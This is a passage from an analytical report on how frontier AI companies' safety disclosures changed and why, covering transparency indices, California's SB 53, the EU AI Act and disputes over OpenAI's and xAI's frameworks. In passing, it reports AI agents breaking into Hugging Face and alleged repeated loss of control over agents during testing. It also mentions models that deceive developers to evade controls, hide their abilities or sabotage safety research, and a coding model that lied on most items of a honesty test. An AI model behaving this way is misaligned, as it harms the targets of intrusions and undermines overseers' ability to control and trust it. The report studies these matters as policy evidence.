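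The D- is the most useful of these marks for judging how well xAI tests for dangerous capabilities and reports the results. The score of 14 seems fair for Grok 3 but is out of date. The 80% deserves the least weight because it doesn't separate xAI from Anthropic, while the other two scorings put them far apart. Mamirov and colleagues also don't name OpenAI among the companies at about 80%, although they found that GPT-5's model card had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections of the five frontier model cards they read. All three scorings predate the fuller documentation for Grok 4.6.

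### Which comparisons over time hold up

The Transparency Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but neither the rise nor the fall is a good measure of how companies' reports changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) encourages the reading that companies became much more secretive after 2024, although it notes that the criteria had changed.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored companies on public information that its researchers found themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The average score rose by 21 points, and about two-thirds of that rise (14.2 points) came from information that companies disclosed for the first time through this process. The gain was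 real because the information became public, but much of it came about because the researchers asked, so it is weak evidence that companies' ordinary system cards had improved.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers also rewrote the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. Before, a company could earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has published scores for the 2025 companies on the old indicators, so the net effect is unknown.

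Changes in which companies the researchers scored account for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the headline figure. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 5 or 6 points on average. Eight of them had a combined net loss of 46 points, despite large gains by IBM and Writer, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than 10. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the top scorer of 2024, a collaboration that includes Hugging Face, was no longer in the index.

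Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. This is probably partly because more open companies are more willing to take part. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released the model's weights, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. But a company that writes its own report can reveal things that researchers would never find. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic stopped submitting its own, although it responded to the team's draft, so its five-point drop could easily be due to the change in method.

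Comparisons between companies that went through the same changes are more reliable. Meta and IBM both wrote their own reports in both years and answered the same questions as each other each time. Their scores were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. The new indicators might suit one company better than the other, but probably not by enough to explain that increase, so it is reasonable to conclude that Meta became less open relative to IBM.

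The best evidence of a decline in disclosure is a specific fact that a company used to disclose and then withheld. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta used to disclose the type and number of its training chips, then disclosed only the type. These are declines regardless of how average scores changed, but they concern how companies built their models, so they don't show that reporting of dangerous-capability tests got worse.

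Searches in December 2026 found no 2026 edition of the Transparency Index, so its newest scores can't show whether the companies' 2026 system cards improved on earlier ones.

The last two editions of FLI's index are more comparable. FLI kept 35 indicators, added two and changed little about the panel. Both new indicators are in the Current Harms domain, so the Risk Assessment indicators stayed the same. A large move such as xAI's probably reflects a real change, though some of it may be due to the missing survey. OpenAI's slip from C+ to C could be due to the new indicators, a new panel member or chance.

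Comparisons across all four editions need more caution because the companies and indicators changed more. The reviewers' expectations may also have risen as models became more dangerous, in which case a steady C+ could hide some improvement. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest in early December 2026.

The automated scoring and the framework scoring each describe a single point in time. Mamirov and colleagues plan to track documents across model versions, which would take little effort, but a rising score would mean little until someone had checked the automated labels against human readers' judgments. Stelling and colleagues' criteria would be easier to reuse because they published their reasoning for every score. Repeating their scoring would probably give different results, since several companies have since revised their frameworks. FLI found that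 some of the new versions were fuller, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

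## What caused the changes

Companies rarely explain why they start disclosing something, so outsiders have to infer the reason. A law, promise or scandal can have caused a change only if it came first. The case for it is stronger if the companies it concerned changed more than others, or if they cite it as a reason. It is hardest to establish whether the companies would have made the change anyway.

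The table ranks the main possible causes by how well the evidence supports them, so a cause can rank high even if its effect was small.

| Candidate | What it best explains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests from outsiders | New answers to specific questions | Strong, but the effect is narrow and may not last |
| Models reaching capability thresholds | Reporting on safeguards | Strong |
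| Public incidents | Reports about those incidents | Strong for these reports, weak for system cards |
| Laws | Documents written for compliance, and possibly xAI's fuller reporting | Moderate for the first, weak for the second |
| Seoul commitments of 2024 | Safety frameworks | Moderate for frameworks, weak for test reports |
| Imitation among companies | Similar changes at several companies in mid-2025 | Weak |
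| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing yet | Too early to judge |

### Requests from outside scorers

The best causal evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. When its researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The disclosures answered specific questions, so the requests very likely explain why companies made them then.

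Average scores fell in 2025, but the questions and the set of companies had also changed, so the fall doesn't show that requests for disclosure had stopped working. Still, a smaller share of companies agreed to submit reports, and OpenAI and Meta withheld some facts they had disclosed a year earlier. Requests seem to work only while companies are willing to answer, and nothing obliges companies to disclose the same information the next year.

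The index also covers little about dangerous-capability tests. For those, the nearest equivalent is Reed and colleagues' contact with the companies' safety teams before publishing their STREAM scores. OpenAI has since published the indicative thresholds Reed and colleagues urged it to share, and has switched to the harder version of the virology test. But its GPT-6 Astra card still gave no sample questions for the laboratory tests, although Reed and colleagues had asked for those too.

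SecureBio's recommendation could easily have led OpenAI to switch to the harder version, whatever OpenAI thought of the STREAM scores. There is therefore better evidence that outside contact can change a report than that STREAM changed one.

### More capable models

The four companies that began to rely on safeguards in mid-2025 said they did so because their best models might now help extremists make bioweapons. Their safety frameworks called for stronger protections at that point, so they had new protections to report.

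In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that it was treating a launch as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework prohibits releasing such a model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The company listed safeguards including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

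A more capable model doesn't by itself lead to more disclosure. DeepSeek's card for V3.2, for example, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Crossing a capability threshold changes a report when the company has promised to act at that threshold, so the frameworks partly caused the changes.

Better models can also make other causes look more important than they are. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. Meanwhile, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. If those three companies disclose more in future,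 the agreements will look like the cause, but the same advance in models' hacking ability could have prompted both the agreements and the disclosure.

### Public incidents

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson later listed what OpenAI had done since the incident, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. The company thus attributes these reports to the attack, and they could not have existed without it.

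OpenAI would have found this attack hard to keep quiet because another company knew about it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is accurate, publicity led to a full account of this attack, but the state's lawyers still lacked details of many other incidents.

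*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's public blog post. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, but the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

California's law might not have required a report either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. So OpenAI's public account seems to have gone beyond what the law clearly required.

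Any effect on ordinary system cards is harder to trace. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August after incidents involving its own models. Incidents can therefore change a risk report's conclusion, but this isn't evidence that companies now describe their biology tests any better.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists the basic contents:

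- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

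These requirements are much looser than STREAM's. A company could touch on all four summaries without naming a test or giving a score, for example by writing that it had tested a model for every risk in its framework, that all results were below its thresholds, that one outside group had tested the biology risks, and that the usual safeguards were in place. A court might consider that too thin, but *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

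SB 53 also keeps some information from the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but under the final law the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Anthropic therefore went beyond SB 53's public requirements when it discussed unreleased models in its August risk report.

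Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. STREAM has a similar rule for withheld details, but it also requires an independent body to confirm that it has seen them.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government the power to check it. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, but the final version uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

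In the EU, companies that follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office a model report justifying their assessment of a model's risks. The table separates what companies publish under each law from what they send to a regulator.

| Law | Public | To a regulator | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report for each covered release | Risk summaries for in-house use; critical incidents | Optional, but large developers must disclose the extent |
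| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incidents, within 72 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Incidents, usually within 15 days | Required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; safety framework, possibly in shortened form | Model report; serious incidents; documents and model access on request | Required by the Code, with exceptions |

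A company could greatly improve the model reports it sends to Brussels, and a researcher scoring public system cards would see no difference.

The EU can impose larger penalties than California. Its maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

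But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began on August 2 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card ten days later, so those requests had little time to influence it.

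### Whether the laws changed the reports

Several of the most detailed reports came before SB 53 took effect. The cards that Reed and colleagues scored date from spring 2025, Anthropic published its pilot risk report that October, and Google DeepMind published its full report on Gemini 3 Pro in November. Companies may have been preparing for SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. The EU's duties, which had applied since August, fit the timing of the autumn documents better. But timing is weak evidence that the duties caused the change if a company had already published detailed cards without them.

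The law's coverage matches the pattern of reporting even less well. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts only three models above SB 53's computing threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If that is right, the law covered none of the Anthropic models whose long reports led the field, while xAI, which built two of the three models, had some of the poorest reporting. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in July 2026, using evidence up to June 3, five months after SB 53 took effect.

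The estimates have gaps because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used. A company may also follow SB 53 as a precaution when a model is near the law's threshold. Even so, SB 53 can't be the main reason that Anthropic reports more than xAI.

xAI's fuller documentation for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, is a better candidate. If SB 53 was responsible, the effect took seven months to appear. It appeared in the same month that the EU gained its enforcement powers, so the timing fits both laws. Unless xAI explains its decision, outsiders can't separate the two, or rule out that the company simply caught up with its competitors.

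SB 53 clearly caused Anthropic to publish one document. Shortly before the law took effect, the company issued a Frontier Compliance Framework designed to satisfy it, as Gallagher describes. The framework is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular protections. It therefore added little for readers who already had the voluntary policy.

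System cards are less helpful for judging whether lawyers shaped their text. A card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires without mentioning the law, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence either way.

The companies also influenced the laws. In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough. CSIS found that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. To meet objections to SB 53, for example, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

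CSIS calls the process "coevolution" because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in California, New York and Brussels. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and STREAM, co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53, and was vice-chair of the EU group that drafted the Code's transparency rules. When the same people shape the laws and the scorings, it is hard to separate a company's response to one from its response to the other.

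The laws may do more to stop companies from cutting back on what they publish. In April 2025, OpenAI could skip a safety report for GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model". SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whatever the company calls it. A company can still lawfully skip the report for a capable model if its training falls below the threshold.

Whether SB 53 requires a new report for an updated model depends partly on what counts as a substantial modification. The law requires a company's framework to describe how it decides this, but lets the company choose the test. SB 53 was already in force when Google released its Deep Think update in February 2026 without new risk results.

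More evidence on incidents should be available soon. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. These summaries won't show whether system cards have improved, but they may show how much information regulators received that the public did not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

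In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it.

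Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, found no ambiguity in the documents, and neither did Zvi Mowshowitz or Steven Adler. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the newer model lacked the ability.

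Before 2026, a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework would have been about a broken promise. SB 53 now allows a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its framework, though only the attorney general can sue for it. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If the case went to court, a sincere but mistaken reading of the framework would not excuse OpenAI.

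Vague wording still makes the case hard to prove. The attorney general would have to show either that the framework required the safeguards however autonomous the model was, or that the model had an ability that OpenAI says it cannot yet measure definitively. The state would also have to show that the model was large enough to fall under the law, though Nolan does not report OpenAI disputing this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

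xAI had the opposite problem in August 2025, before SB 53 existed. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Anyone could compare the two numbers, but no penalty followed from them. OpenAI faced a possible penalty, but its framework was too loosely worded for outsiders to show a clear breach. A law of this kind would work better if it also required companies to state their thresholds precisely.

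The dispute may be the clearest sign of SB 53's influence on an OpenAI system card. A month after the law made the framework binding, OpenAI used the card to explain how it read a disputed passage. OpenAI said it was clarifying the wording, so the link to the law is only an inference. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the card that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and without that admission the Midas Project would have had less evidence.

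After the Hugging Face attack, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it had misled the public and broken its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The case may still involve SB 53, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws, but the state didn't rely on SB 53 alone.

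### Voluntary promises and imitation

Twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks and assess their models' risks. xAI's behaviour is the clearest sign that the commitments had an effect. It published a draft framework in February 2025, the month of its self-imposed deadline, but the draft was mostly placeholders. A fuller version followed six months late. Without the promise, xAI would have had little reason to publish an unfinished document then.

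The commitments had much less effect on how companies reported individual tests. Google, for instance, had signed them but released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A company could keep its promise to publish a framework and still say very little about how it tested a model.

Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The accord dates from September 29, so it can't explain changes in earlier reports. Some later changes also had other origins. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic denied the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mythos 5.1 came out at the start of September, so that promise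 seems to have come before the accord.

Companies may also have copied one another. Anthropic was the first of four companies to concede the bioweapons risk in 2025, and the other three followed within three months. The timing could reflect imitation, or the companies could have reached the same conclusion separately, since their models were improving at about the same time and each company was interpreting its own tests.

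Companies have often failed to copy details that would have been easy to add, which suggests that imitation was not a strong cause of the changes. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score in 2025, but OpenAI's text on the same test still lacked them in September 2026. No other company is known to have followed Anthropic in publishing outside reviews of its own risk reports.

### Pressures against disclosure

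Competition can affect a report's conclusions as well as its length. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Crossing some thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

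Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change weakened the policy, but it may have made candid reporting easier, because admitting that a model is near a threshold now has milder consequences for the company. Anthropic's growing doubts about its biology results later that year are consistent with this, though the models were also becoming more capable.

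Tight testing schedules before a release probably reduce disclosure too. A rushed team may skip repeat runs or have no time to recruit human experts, which leaves it with no uncertainty estimate or human baseline to report. But time pressure does not explain well why a team would leave out the number of runs or a sample question, since it already has both. Companies seldom publish how long they spent on each test, so there is little direct evidence of how much detail a longer schedule would add.

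Laws can also discourage specific commitments. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a precise threshold can be fined for ignoring it, and a vague threshold makes that much less likely. Anthropic's decision to keep its detailed policy separate from its legal compliance document fits that incentive. In the California lawsuit, the state is using OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards as evidence that the company misled people. Lawyers at other companies may well respond by advising them to make fewer specific claims.

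Commercial secrecy increasingly hinders reports on AI research, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. Neither SB 53 nor the Seoul commitments would stop developers from withholding trade secrets.

The state laws may not last. A presidential order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override them, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress did, American companies would still have duties in Europe, but these mostly concern documents for regulators. How much the companies still published in the United States would be a good measure of the state laws' effect.
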